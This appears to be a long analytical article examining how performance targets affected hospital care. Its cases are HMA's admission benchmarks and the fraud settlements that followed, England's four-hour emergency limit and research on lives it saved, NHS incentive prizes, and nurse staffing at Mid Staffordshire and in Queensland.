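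Grading doctors on their override rate caused the problem. Suppose the software flags 100 patients and 50 of them need a bed. A doctor who judges every case correctly overrides the other 50 and fails, because overrides must stay below 35%. To pass, the doctor can override no more than 34 and must admit 16 people who should have gone home. Doctors can judge every case correctly and still pass only if the software is right about more than 65% of the patients it flags.

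A hospital that wanted better decisions would have someone with clinical training review the charts behind a high override rate and, if the doctor had been right, adjust the software's criteria. Meyer and Cowling describe two chart reviews. Around February 2010, EmCare's chief medical officer for HMA's hospitals reviewed overrides at Lancaster Regional in Pennsylvania and found no patient whom doctors had wrongly discharged. HMA's divisional vice-president kept demanding a higher admission rate. The same officer reviewed charts at Lake Norman Regional in North Carolina, found no missed admissions and praised the doctors, and HMA replaced their group anyway. Both accounts come from Meyer, but the reviewer had a commercial reason to find missed admissions, because HMA was EmCare's client and wanted more patients admitted.

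HMA admitted that managers questioned doctors who sent patients home, but it described no comparable scrutiny of doctors who hospitalized too many. A tool meant to improve decisions would guard against both unnecessary hospital stays and wrongly sending patients home.

Hospitals audited by Medicare have used similar software under the opposite incentive, to avoid unnecessary admissions. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) examines a programme in which auditors checked hospital stays and reclaimed payment for unnecessary ones. Every dollar that Medicare spent on monitoring saved the government $24 to $29, mostly by deterring unnecessary care. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, heavily audited hospitals were more likely to buy software that checks records against insurers' rules to help judge whether an admission is necessary. Auditing an extra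 1% of a hospital's admissions reduced admissions by 2%, and the patients whom hospitals became less likely to admit were no more likely to return because of a missed diagnosis. So the software itself does not push doctors towards admission, and at HMA that pressure came from the benchmark and from what happened to doctors who missed it.

### Whistleblowers

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly bills it falsely. It also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Willett (2026), a federal appeals judge, describes the procedure in a November opinion. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so at first only the government knows about it. The government has 60 days, which a court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines,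 the whistleblower may carry on alone, though the government can still step in later and ask the court to dismiss the suit.

Eight such suits were filed against HMA, and the government joined all of them in January 2014. The Justice Department's *Government Intervenes in Lawsuits Against Health Management Associates Inc. Hospital Chain* lists them. Thomas Mason and Steven Folstad, whose medical group staffed two HMA emergency departments in North Carolina, filed theirs in September 2010. They alleged that HMA had given their contract to EmCare because they resisted the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *Two Charlotte Area Hospitals Among $260 Million Global Settlement Between Hospital Chain*. The conduct HMA admitted to continued until at least 2012. Such suits are kept secret to protect the investigation, so they may do nothing for patients for years.

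HMA's director of compliance, Paul Meyer, a former FBI agent (not the Meyer who sued with Cowling), told CBS News that he audited four hospitals, found hundreds of thousands of dollars in improper billing and warned the chief executive in person. HMA later fired him. The company said that an outside law firm had investigated and found nothing to support an allegation of fraud.

### The settlements

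In September 2018 HMA agreed to pay over $260 million, most of it for matters unrelated to admission targets. According to the Justice Department's *Hospital Chain Will Pay Over $260 Million to Resolve False Billing* (2018), about $149 million settled claims that HMA had paid doctors for referrals, for example through free office space, and $12 million settled claims of inflated emergency charges. For the admissions scheme, HMA agreed to pay $62.5 million in civil settlements and a $35 million criminal penalty. A subsidiary that had owned Carlisle Regional also agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit health care fraud. Its fine was $2.5 million according to the agreement, though a later government release gives $3.25 million. The targets therefore cost HMA about $100 million, less than 2% of one year's revenue.

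At a gap of $3,400 per stay, $62.5 million corresponds to about 18,000 unnecessary admissions, or roughly one a week at each of 70 hospitals for five years. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the sum was a compromise, covered only patients over 65 in government programmes, and may include damages beyond the government's actual loss.

EmCare had already paid $29.6 million in December 2017 to settle allegations that it took bonuses and contracts from HMA in return for recommending admissions. Mason and Folstad received $6.2 million of that. According to the Justice Department's *Former CEO of Hospital Chain to Pay $3.46 Million*, Gary Newsome, HMA's chief executive from September 2008 to July 2013, paid $3.46 million in 2019 to settle allegations that he had caused the false billing and the payments to emergency doctors. Neither settlement included a finding of liability.

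By then HMA belonged to Community Health Systems, a larger chain that had bought it in January 2014 and removed its board and senior executives. The new owner bore the cost of the 2018 settlement, although it knew about the investigations when it bought HMA and may have paid a lower price because of them.

Whistleblower suits brought in over $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion that the government won under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, according to Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026). In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the provisions allowing such suits were unconstitutional. An appeals court overturned that ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent the case back for the judge to consider whether the provisions take away executive power that belongs to the president (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA*,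 2026). If the provisions were struck down, an emergency doctor could still report a scheme like HMA's to the government but could no longer sue on its behalf.

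## England's four-hour limit on emergency department stays

Like HMA, England's National Health Service (NHS) gave emergency doctors a numerical target and threatened the jobs of managers who missed it, and its doctors admitted patients who did not need a bed. But the English target measured how long patients spent in the emergency department, whereas HMA's benchmarks measured revenue. The English target is probably the strongest case for a throughput target in hospitals, because the evidence suggests it saved thousands of lives a year.

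### The rule and its penalties

The government announced the limit in 2000, and it took full effect in December 2004. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of their arrival. In November 2010 the government lowered the requirement to 95%. The limit covers the whole stay, including examination and treatment, not only the wait to see a doctor.

The main study of the rule's effects is *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by the economists Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023). Their 2019 working paper of the same title describes the incentives in more detail. Managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011–12 a hospital that fell below 95% in any week also paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed more than four hours, while the average emergency visit earned it $140. A department with 1,000 patients a week could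 therefore keep 50 of them past four hours without paying, but keeping 51 would cost it about $15,300.

Hospitals bought software that tracked how long each patient had been there and changed the colour of the screen as the limit approached. Most departments also assigned staff to watch the clock and tell doctors when a decision was due.

### Estimating stays without the limit

Gruber and colleagues studied the rule using the pattern of patients' departures. Their data covered 24.7 million visits to 184 major emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when most hospitals met or nearly met the target. A difference-in-differences study was impossible because the rule applied to every English hospital at once and nobody had systematically recorded lengths of stay before 2004.

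The number of patients leaving emergency departments rose sharply just before the four-hour mark and dropped just after it. More than 10% of all patients left in the ten minutes before the limit, according to *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the economists worked. Records from a large Californian hospital showed no such spike.

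The researchers used the spike to estimate what would have happened without the rule, by a method called bunching. They counted departures in each ten-minute interval and fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out those from three hours to six hours and 40 minutes, which the rule might have changed. They then extended the curve across the gap. They chose the end of the gap so that the extra departures before four hours equalled the missing ones afterwards. The difference between the curve and the actual counts is the estimated effect of the rule.

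The spike does not appear to come mainly from staff entering false times. Invented times tend to favour certain final digits, and a check for this pattern suggested that fewer than 1% of records were wrong. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, a gap that staff would have closed if they had been falsifying records freely.

The rule shortened the average stay by seven minutes across all patients, and by 21 minutes among those who left within the range of waiting times it affected. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the rule, but left earlier because of it, saved an average of 59 minutes. These figures compare stays under the rule with what they would be if it were suddenly removed while staff and computers stayed the same, so they exclude any benefit from the people and equipment that hospitals added to meet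 the target in its early years.

### More admissions and fewer deaths

Measuring the effect on care took another step. Patients who need long stays are usually sicker, so moving some of them into the fourth hour would raise the admission and death rates of that group even if their care did not change. The researchers therefore calculated the rate to expect from the new mix of patients and compared it with the real one:

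effect of the rule = real rate − [ρ × rate for early leavers + (1 − ρ) × rate for late leavers]

Early leavers are patients who would have left in the fourth hour anyway, and late leavers are those who would have stayed longer without the rule. ρ is the share of early leavers in the group. Suppose ρ is 0.6, so that every 100 patients include 60 early leavers and 40 late leavers. Without the rule, doctors would admit 30% of the early leavers and 50% of the late leavers, for an expected 18 + 20 = 38 admissions. If doctors actually admit 43, the rule has added five admissions.

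The real figures were close to those in this example. The expected admission rate was 37.9%, and the rule added 4.6 points, an increase of 12%. About three-quarters of the extra admissions were patients whom doctors would otherwise have sent home. Emergency staff ordered 5% more tests per patient, probably to reach a decision sooner. The extra admissions led to no significant increase in days spent in hospital or in procedures, so many of them seem to have been placeholders to meet the four-hour limit. The government still paid for them, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%, or $126 per affected patient.

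Deaths within 30 days were about 2.5%, compared with an expected 2.9%, a drop of 14%. After a year the drop was 0.3 percentage points on a base of 9%, or about 3%. So roughly 70% of the deaths avoided in the first month had not occurred a year later, which suggests that the rule did more than postpone deaths by a few weeks. But the one-year estimate is much less certain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% fewer deaths to no change.

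The extra cost of $129 per patient, divided by 0.003 deaths avoided per patient, is $43,000 per life saved. Gruber and colleagues assume that the benefit lasts only a year, so they treat this as the cost of one extra year of life. That was at the upper end of what the NHS usually pays for a year of life, but the cost per year would be much lower if survivors lived for several years.

One estimate is that 17,800 people survived at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts the number at about 15,000, which appears to be based on deaths over a full year.

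Either number is surprisingly large. If the rule saved seven minutes per patient on average, and 59 minutes for each patient whose stay it shortened, it shortened about one stay in eight, or roughly 1.5 million a year. That implies about one death avoided for every 80 people who left an hour sooner. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine estimates one extra death for every 72 patients who spend eight to 12 hours in the department, and saving an hour around the four-hour mark probably doesn't prevent nearly as many deaths as avoiding a stay that long. Some of the benefit may have gone to patients who would have left on time anyway, because staff cannot tell on arrival who will be late and may hurry everyone. Otherwise the estimate is probably too high. If the true effect were half as large, the rule would still have saved several thousand lives a year, at about $86,000 each.

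### Speed or extra admissions

The rule changed both how quickly patients moved through the emergency department and how many of them doctors admitted, and either change could have saved lives. To separate the two effects, the researchers looked for groups of patients in which one change was much larger than the other.

The researchers first compared 36 groups of diagnoses. Stays shortened more for patients with more dangerous conditions, because more of them would otherwise have stayed past four hours, but their admissions did not increase more. Deaths fell most in these groups. Part of this pattern would appear whatever the cause, because sicker patients have more deaths to prevent, but the link between shorter stays and fewer deaths also held when the researchers measured the fall in deaths as a percentage.

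They then compared busy and quiet days on the wards. When the wards are full, staff have fewer beds for placeholder admissions. On those days the rule added fewer admissions but shortened emergency department stays by about as much as usual. The fall in deaths was no smaller, which suggests that the extra admissions were not what saved lives.

The causes of death also suggest that faster care reduced mortality. About 70% of the reduction came from circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which get worse quickly without treatment. By diagnosis, deaths fell most among patients with sepsis, stroke and other vascular problems. Cancer deaths did not change significantly, and an hour in an emergency department should make little difference to them. Nearly half of the time saved came from starting treatment sooner, and most of the rest came from shorter treatment in the department,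 which let admitted patients see a specialist sooner.

### Whether staff chose whom to hurry

The estimate of lives saved is valid only if the patients staff moved sooner to meet the limit were typical of all those who would otherwise have stayed longer. If staff hurried the healthiest and left the sickest past four hours, the death rate among patients who left before the four-hour mark would be lower than expected even if the limit saved no lives.

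Gruber and colleagues tested this by applying the same calculation to patient characteristics that the rule cannot change, such as age. Any apparent effect on these would show that staff had been selective about whom they hurried. They found no significant difference in age, in the share of patients who came by ambulance, or in the risk of death predicted from patients' records. Two checks failed slightly, with men making up half a percentage point less of the group than expected and scores for past illness 4% higher. The higher scores mean that staff hurried slightly sicker people, which would tend to make the estimate of lives saved too low.

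Staff also had little opportunity to choose among patients, because in a typical hour only three or four in a department were approaching the limit and about as many doctors were on duty.

These checks are reassuring but cannot rule out selection. The records contain age, sex, ambulance arrival and past hospital diagnoses, which together explain only about 6% of the variation in who dies. They do not include how ill a patient looked at three and a half hours. Patients too unstable to move might have stayed past four hours, which would make the rule look more effective than it was. The cancer result is evidence against a large bias of this kind, because keeping the frailest patients past four hours should also have lowered cancer deaths among those who left in time.

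### What a pass mark does to attention

Under a four-hour limit, a stay of three hours and 59 minutes counts as a success and one of four hours and one minute counts as a failure. The limit also gives staff no further reason to hurry once a patient has stayed longer than four hours, because a stay of five hours counts the same as one of 15.

The working paper found that staff did shift their attention towards patients who were about to exceed the limit. When many people in a department were nearing four hours, new arrivals with expected stays of three to four hours waited longer. The paper found no such effect for new arrivals with shorter expected stays. Most of the patients who waited longer were therefore in the group whose deaths the study measured, so the estimated fall in deaths already accounts for much of the harm to them. The study provides less evidence about patients who had already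 stayed well past the four-hour limit.

Staff accounts of the target conflict. A medical student wrote that colleagues referred to patients "by their time", and that managers turned up at around three and a half hours wanting the patient moved anywhere else, even someone having a heart attack. An emergency nurse recalled that before the target "there were people on trolleys for 12 hours", some of whom were still there when the next day's shift began. Both accounts may be accurate, since the target can make staff treat patients less humanely near the limit and still spare people a night on a trolley. Pressure to meet the target was also a factor at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became notorious for neglecting its patients.

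### A standard that hospitals no longer meet

NHS hospitals last met the 95% standard over a full year in 2013–14. NHS England's *Statistical commentary July 2026* (2026) still gives 95% as the official standard, but the health service now works towards lower interim goals, which were 76% for March 2024 and 78% for March 2025 and March 2026. The next goal is an average of 85% across 2028–29.

*Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (September 2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that the share of patients who left within four hours fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and recovered to 74.9% in 2025–26. In major emergency departments it was only 60.9%. The share who stayed 12 hours or more rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10%. The watchdog estimates that 1.2 million stays in 2025 lasted between 12 and 24 hours and more than 500,000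 lasted longer, though NHS England has doubts about the data on the longest stays. In October 2026 alone, more than 170,000 people stayed over 12 hours, according to the president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, quoted in *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon* (Church, 2026).

Official statisticians found that people who spend 12 hours or more in the emergency department are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who spend two hours, though some of that difference is probably because they were sicker when they arrived. NHS England did not set a numerical limit on these stays until 2025, when it capped them at 10% of attendances. It met that limit in 2025–26.

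The main obstacle to meeting the limit is now a shortage of free ward beds, which emergency doctors cannot fix by working faster. Emergency departments admitted 3.7 million patients in 2011–12 and 4.8 million in 2025–26, while the number of general hospital beds fell slightly, from about 106,000 to 103,000. Hospitals fill 92% of their beds on average, and in April 2026 patients well enough to leave accounted for almost 15% of bed days. Between 2021 and 2025 the NHS increased its hospital doctors by 34% and its nurses by 23%, but waiting times did not improve in proportion. NHS England's analysis suggests that having 115,000 to 120,000 beds might bring performance back to 95%.

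The lower goals also protect fewer of the sickest patients. About 15% of visits end in admission. To reach 95%, the NHS has to get at least two-thirds of those patients to a ward within four hours, even if everyone else leaves on time. It could reach 85% with hardly any of them on a ward in time, if staff dealt quickly with everyone else, such as patients with sprains and minor infections. Departments do not work this way in practice, but the closer a goal gets to 85%, the less pressure it puts on hospitals to find beds.

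### Payments for a good March

NHS England has added cash prizes to the interim goals. For 2024–25 it offered £150 million for buildings and equipment to regional health boards and to hospital trusts, which each run one or more NHS hospitals. Some prizes, including the first for reducing 12-hour stays, rewarded results over the whole year, while others depended only on results in March 2025.

The RCEM analysed the results in *Capital Incentive Schemes* (Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle, 2025). Nationally, the share of patients leaving within four hours rose from 73.4% in February to 75% in March 2025, about half the rise of a year earlier. Both the four-hour and 12-hour figures worsened in April, after the prize period ended, whereas performance had continued to improve after the previous year's scheme.

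The pattern was clearer at some individual trusts. One raised its four-hour figure from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March, then declined more steeply than any other winner in its category. Three trusts that had jumped into the top ten for March dropped out in April, when their figures fell by 2.3 to 7.1 percentage points.

Boothman and colleagues argue that the national gains were coincidental and that the prizes encouraged trusts to game the figures. These claims conflict if they refer to the same trusts, since prizes that had no effect could not have caused gaming. The most likely explanation is that most trusts ignored the March prize and a few made an all-out effort to win it. The end of winter cannot explain a gain as large as 21 points in one month.

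A last-minute effort to meet the limit can still get patients faster care. A clinician at a department that improved sharply described managers challenging wards to send patients home, an extra porter, an operations manager on duty until 10pm and surgeons collecting their own patients. Patients started to reach the wards within four hours for the first time in months. It should worry the NHS that hospitals knew how to provide this faster care and did not keep it up.

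Some trusts also gained because NHS England added patients from nearby minor injury units, nearly all of whom leave within four hours, to their results. One trust ranked 93rd on its own figures and eighth after this adjustment. Eight winners in the two top-ten categories had such patients in their results, and six of those trusts would have missed the top ten otherwise. The rule had the sensible aim of encouraging hospitals to send minor cases elsewhere, but it made the ranking a poor guide to how well a major emergency department was treating its patients.

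NHS England changed the prizes for March 2026. To share in £80 million, a trust's major department had to get 90% of patients out within four hours and keep 12-hour stays below 5%, or be among the most improved on the four-hour measure while also reducing 12-hour stays. Linking the two measures, much as Boothman and colleagues had recommended, makes it harder to win by hurrying minor cases while the sickest patients wait, but the prizes still depended on one month's performance.

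In March, 77.1% of patients left within four hours, the best result since summer 2021 but short of the 78% goal, according to RCEM's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026). More than 135,000 people still stayed 12 hours or longer. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, reported a figure of 72.5% for January, but performance usually improves as winter ends, so the whole rise cannot be attributed to the payments. The 2028–29 goal of 85% is an annual average, so a single good March would not be enough to meet it.

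### When the limit helped

The four-hour limit worked in 2011–13 partly because it covered almost everyone, including patients whose urgency staff had failed to recognise. A patient with early sepsis, for example, may look much like one with a bad cold. In 2020 ministers were considering new goals that would include faster treatment for the most severe conditions. The IFS warned that this change could lose the benefit for patients whose illness was hard to recognise, and might tempt hospitals to change recorded diagnoses.

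The four-hour limit was also based on a measure close to what patients needed. Waiting adds to the harm of a stroke or sepsis, so a shorter wait helps the patient even if the manager only cares about avoiding a fine. Admitting more people, as HMA wanted, helps only those who need a bed. The English rule also led to needless admissions, but these were a side effect of moving patients through faster, and the evidence from those years suggests that the benefits outweighed the harm.

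This held while most hospitals had enough beds to meet the limit and the pass mark was high enough to include most patients who needed a bed. The measure is the same today, but a hospital with full wards can improve its score most easily by speeding up the least ill patients. For the sickest patients, the 12-hour figure is now a better guide to whether care is improving.

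## Nurse staffing: cuts at Mid Staffordshire and minimum ratios in Queensland

Pressure to meet the four-hour limit contributed to the trouble at the Mid Staffordshire trust, but the deeper problem was a shortage of nurses, and in 2006 the trust decided to employ even fewer. No investor owned the trust, so private ownership cannot explain what went wrong there. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland set a legal minimum for nurse staffing.

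### A £10 million gap

The trust ran Stafford Hospital and nearby Cannock Chase Hospital. At the government's request, the barrister Robert Francis investigated the care it provided between January 2005 and March 2009. In *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010), he found from the minutes that the board spent the great majority of its time on finance.

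NHS trusts have to break even. Mid Staffordshire's chair told Francis that directors who failed to "get removed". She recalled that officials interviewing her board in December 2005 kept leaving to take phone calls, because that afternoon they were replacing the chair and non-executive directors of another trust that had refused to balance its books.

Mid Staffordshire had been running deficits and owed the regional health authority £1.8 million. In March 2006, weeks before the new financial year, the local body that paid for its care announced a cut of 2% to 3%. The trust then forecast a gap of £10 million, about 9% of its income. In April managers proposed removing 167 full-time posts, 52 of them in nursing. Around the same time they changed the mix of staff on the medical wards from 60 trained nurses for every 40 untrained staff to 40 for every 60. A nurse who objected recalled that the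 divisional manager's "hands were tied", because the division had to save about £450,000.

The board had little idea what the cuts would do. Departments assessed the risks, but the summary did not list the loss of nurses on the medical wards as a risk, and it rated many of the changes in surgery as low impact. No nurse advised the board how the cuts would affect patients, and Francis could find nobody who accepted responsibility for giving that advice. The chair admitted that "we didn't really know how many staff we had got".

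A new director of nursing arrived in December 2006 and ordered a review, which concluded in March 2008 that the trust needed about 120 more full-time nurses. The cuts explain less than half of this shortage, because even if all 52 posts were cut, the trust would already have been about 68 nurses short. Inspectors had warned in 2002 that the trust employed few nurses compared with other hospitals.

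The trust ended 2006–07 with a surplus of £1.1 million. When the board finally began to hire, it set aside £1.15 million for the first 38 or so posts, roughly £30,000 each. At that rate, 120 nurses would have cost £3.6 million a year, more than three times the surplus. The trust was balancing its books partly by not employing nurses its wards needed.

In April 2007 Mid Staffordshire applied to become a foundation trust, a status that gives an NHS trust more independence from government. It presented its record of savings as a strength in the application, and it won the status. According to the chief executive who later replaced the trust's leadership, the board's papers from the period were more about taking over other hospitals than about patients. Francis rejected the claim that the directors had been deceitful. He thought they had acted in good faith but had lost sight of the patients.

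### What patients went through

The inquiry received 966 accounts from members of the public or people acting for them. Most described poor care, though a substantial minority contained only praise. Because people chose whether to write to the inquiry, these numbers cannot show how common neglect was, but the accounts are detailed and many resemble one another. Of 33 cases that Francis heard in person, 22 involved patients who got no help to reach a toilet, or whom staff left on a commode or in soiled sheets. About half involved problems with food and drink, such as staff putting meals out of patients' reach and later taking them away untouched.

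In the summer of 2006, a 67-year-old woman having chemotherapy for bone cancer went into Stafford Hospital. Her family asked for her to be isolated because her immune system was weak, but nurses said that this was unnecessary and that they had no room. Within days she had caught *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads easily in hospitals. Her daughter once spent half an hour looking for a nurse before cleaning her mother herself. Another time, the woman's foot stayed tangled in the sheets all night because she could not get a nurse's attention.

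Francis attributed some of the neglect to staff who were present but did not care. More often he blamed a shortage of staff to look after elderly and confused patients. That judgement rests on testimony that nobody cross-examined as lawyers would in court.

### Why the figures looked better than the wards

Most of the trust's internal figures depended on the same overstretched staff. Patients often fell when nobody was watching, and the accuracy of the fall records was doubtful. Staff believed that managers discouraged incident reports that blamed a shortage of nurses. The board saw complaints only as broad themes, so it did not learn that the hospital kept promising to fix the same problems.

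Staff raised concerns without success. Lintern, in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, describes evidence from a second, larger inquiry, also chaired by Francis, that reported in 2013. After Helene Donnelly, an emergency nurse, raised concerns in October 2007, colleagues told her to "watch her back", and she became too frightened to walk to her car at night. A junior doctor took his concerns to the dean responsible for his training, who did nothing.

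In April 2007 the trust's hospital standardised mortality ratio, an external measure that compares deaths with the number expected for similar patients nationally, came out at 127, where 100 is average. The trust blamed errors in its records. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, did not accept that explanation and investigated from March to October 2008.

By 2008–09 the ratio had dropped to 89.6, and a published hospital guide put the trust among the 14 best in the country for patient safety. The new chief executive suspected that the improvement came from better record-keeping, faster emergency care and the hospital no longer treating strokes or heart attacks, but said he had no evidence. Around the time the guide appeared, the trust had funded about 79 extra nursing posts and filled ten. The trust's care could hardly have gone from dangerous to excellent with so few new nurses,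 so at least one of the two scores measured it poorly.

### How many people died

In March 2009 newspapers reported that between 400 and 1,200 people had died needlessly at the trust. That range did not appear in the Healthcare Commission's report. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* (2013) explains that the commission had removed an estimate from a draft because it feared that people would misread it, and that someone leaked a figure to the press. Lintern says the draft gave the range of 400 to 1,200, whereas the commission's successor told Francis that it gave a single figure of 800.

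Brian Jarman, the Imperial College professor who developed the mortality ratio, gave the inquiry his own figures. In 2007–08, 947 patients died, compared with 813 expected under the model, which gives a ratio of 116 and a difference of 134. The difference was 492 (95% confidence interval 391 to 595) over the three years to March 2008 and 1,197 over 12 years. The 12-year total is almost the same as the newspapers' upper figure but doesn't confirm it, because it covers four times as many years.

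These differences do not measure avoidable deaths. "Expected" means the national average for similar patients, so about half of all hospitals would exceed it even if care were equally good everywhere. The expected number also depends on what the hospital records, and one consultant at the trust said it had coded about a quarter of patients wrongly.

Spiegelhalter (2013), in *Have there been 13 000 needless deaths at 14 NHS trusts?*, criticised a similar headline about other hospitals. He had led the statistical team at an earlier hospital inquiry that used the phrase "excess deaths", and he regretted the phrase because it so easily becomes "needless deaths". He also pointed out that the number of trusts with unusually high death rates depends heavily on the definition used. On one mortality indicator, one definition marks 29 of 142 English trusts and another marks 11.

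Francis refused to estimate how many patients had died because of poor care. To make an estimate, doctors would have had to review about 1,000 emergency deaths a year, many without a post-mortem, and in many cases could not have said whether poor nursing contributed. He still took the statistics seriously. Two American experts he consulted thought that coding was unlikely to explain all the excess deaths and that it would have been "completely irresponsible" not to investigate. A high mortality ratio was a good reason to visit the wards, even though it did not measure how many people had died of neglect.

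The yearly ratios also do not show a jump after the 2006 cuts. They were 126 in 2003–04, 115 in 2004–05, 124 in 2005–06, 127 in 2006–07 and 116 in 2007–08. Either the damage mostly predated the cuts, which fits the review's estimate of missing nurses, or the measure is too crude to detect the cuts' effect. Testing how nurse numbers affect patients requires data from many hospitals.

### From workload to harm

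Suppose a patient starts bleeding internally at two in the morning after an operation. The pulse quickens and the blood pressure falls over several hours, and the patient may sleep through the early signs. A nurse who needs 15 minutes with each patient gets back to this one within an hour if she has four patients, and within two hours if she has eight. The longer delay can kill someone whose complication was treatable.

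Other harms come from work that a busy nurse postpones. Patients who cannot turn over develop pressure sores when nobody moves them, and those who wait too long for help to the toilet get up alone and fall. Infections spread when staff skip hygiene. At Stafford, relatives saw staff use one razor on several patients and one cloth for both ward surfaces and toilets. Falls and infections increased at American hospitals after private equity firms bought them and cut staff.

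The best-known estimate of how nurse staffing affects deaths comes from Pennsylvania. *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (Aiken, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with the records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 hospitals. It measured staffing as the average number of patients that nurses at each hospital reported looking after on their last shift. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of dying within 30 days (confidence interval 3% to 12%). Compounded over four additional patients, this implies 31% higher odds at a hospital with eight patients per nurse than at one with four, or an estimated five more deaths per 1,000 patients.

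The odds of death among patients who developed complications also rose by 7% for each extra patient per nurse. If heavier workloads had mainly caused more complications, the odds of death among all patients should have risen faster than the odds among those with complications. They rose at the same rate, which suggests that the extra deaths came from complications being treated too late. This is only a hint, though, because the data on complications came from billing codes.

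In Pennsylvania, the number of patients per assistant had no relation to deaths, which is relevant to Mid Staffordshire's decision to replace nurses with assistants. Assistants can feed and wash patients, which matters a great deal, but nothing in these data suggests that they can replace registered nurses in noticing when a patient is deteriorating.

The study compared different hospitals at one time, so it cannot prove that workload caused the deaths. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons or richer patients. Before any adjustment, each extra patient per nurse was associated with 14% higher odds of death. Adjusting for patients' illnesses and for the hospital's size, teaching status and technology halved that figure, and adjusting for unmeasured differences might shrink it further.

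### Later tests

Later research covering hundreds of hospitals had much the same weakness. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of staffing research, describes a 2014 review of 35 studies for NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England. The reviewers found strong evidence that lower staffing was associated with more deaths and falls, but nearly all the studies looked at a single point in time, and most compared whole hospitals.

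A stronger design follows the same wards from day to day. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (2025) did this for 626,313 admissions to 185 adult units at four hospital trusts. It counted a day as understaffed if the patient received fewer hours of nursing than the ward's average, which controls for lasting differences in quality between hospitals. Each understaffed day among a patient's first five raised the risk of death by about 8%. Three such days would raise it by about 26%, from 4% to 5% for a typical patient.

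The same study found that patients whose early days in hospital were all understaffed stayed 69% longer. A shortage of nurses alone probably doesn't add that much. Nursing hours per patient fall when a ward fills up, and wards may fill up when patients are sicker, as in a bad winter. This could also explain some of the link between understaffing and deaths, though the models adjust for patients' recorded characteristics.

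*Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, which covers 183,085 patients at eight public hospitals in Catalonia, reports a 59% lower risk of death among patients who received more than 90% of the nursing hours they needed. But sicker patients need more hours, so the same number of nurses covers a smaller share of their needs. Unless the study fully adjusted for how sick patients were, part of the 59% difference reflects illness rather than staffing. The finding that the average patient needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day and got 2.6 is more useful than the 59%.

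### Queensland's minimum ratios

A law that changes staffing at some hospitals and not others is a better test because the hospitals did not choose the change. India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* reports that in 2016 Queensland required selected hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients on day shifts. The state health department commissioned an evaluation from the University of Pennsylvania group that did the 2002 study.

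McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality*, compared 27 hospitals under the rule with 28 exempt hospitals that treated similar patients. They used hospital and death records for about 232,000 medical and surgical patients in 2016 and 257,000 in 2018, and surveyed 17,010 nurses to measure staffing.

| Outcome, 2018 compared with 2016 | Hospitals under the rule | Exempt hospitals |
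|---|---|---|
| Odds of death within 30 days | 11% lower | 7% higher (could be chance) |
| Odds of readmission within 7 days | No change | 6% higher |
| Length of stay | Fell | Fell about 5% less |

Staffing improved mostly where the law applied. Of the 36 hospitals with reliable figures, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse before the rule and 21 did afterwards. Among all the hospitals, one patient fewer per nurse was associated with 7% lower odds of death, 7% lower odds of readmission and 3% shorter stays. The mortality figure matches the Pennsylvania estimate from nearly 20 years earlier, and the Queensland study had a better design. However, the two studies share a senior researcher, and the confidence interval for the Queensland mortality figure (1% to 14%) nearly reaches zero.

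The fall in deaths is larger than the change in staffing can easily explain. The odds of death fell by about 17% relative to the exempt hospitals. If having one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds by 7%, a 17% fall would take a cut of about two and a half patients per nurse. That is a very big change for a rule that moved only nine of 36 hospitals below 4.5 patients per nurse. Part of the gap comes from the rise in deaths at the exempt hospitals, which may have been chance. The researchers had only one measurement before the law, so they could not check whether death rates in the two groups were already diverging. The 7% is therefore a safer guide than the 17% to what a similar law might do elsewhere.

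McHugh and colleagues calculated that the costs avoided through shorter stays and fewer readmissions were more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. But an avoided day in hospital saves only a little food and medicine unless the hospital closes the bed or uses it for someone else. Queensland's hospitals probably had other patients who needed the beds, in which case the benefit was extra treatment, not money in the budget.

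Even if nurses save more than their wages, hospitals may not hire enough of them without a law, partly because the hospital does not receive all the savings. An American hospital on a fixed payment per stay gains from a shorter stay but loses a paid admission when a patient does not need to return, apart from any readmission penalty it avoids. The savings can also come too late to help with the current budget. Mid Staffordshire had to save £10 million within a financial year, and nurses' wages are due every month, whereas the benefit arrives later and is not recorded separately in the accounts.

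### Burnout and moral injury

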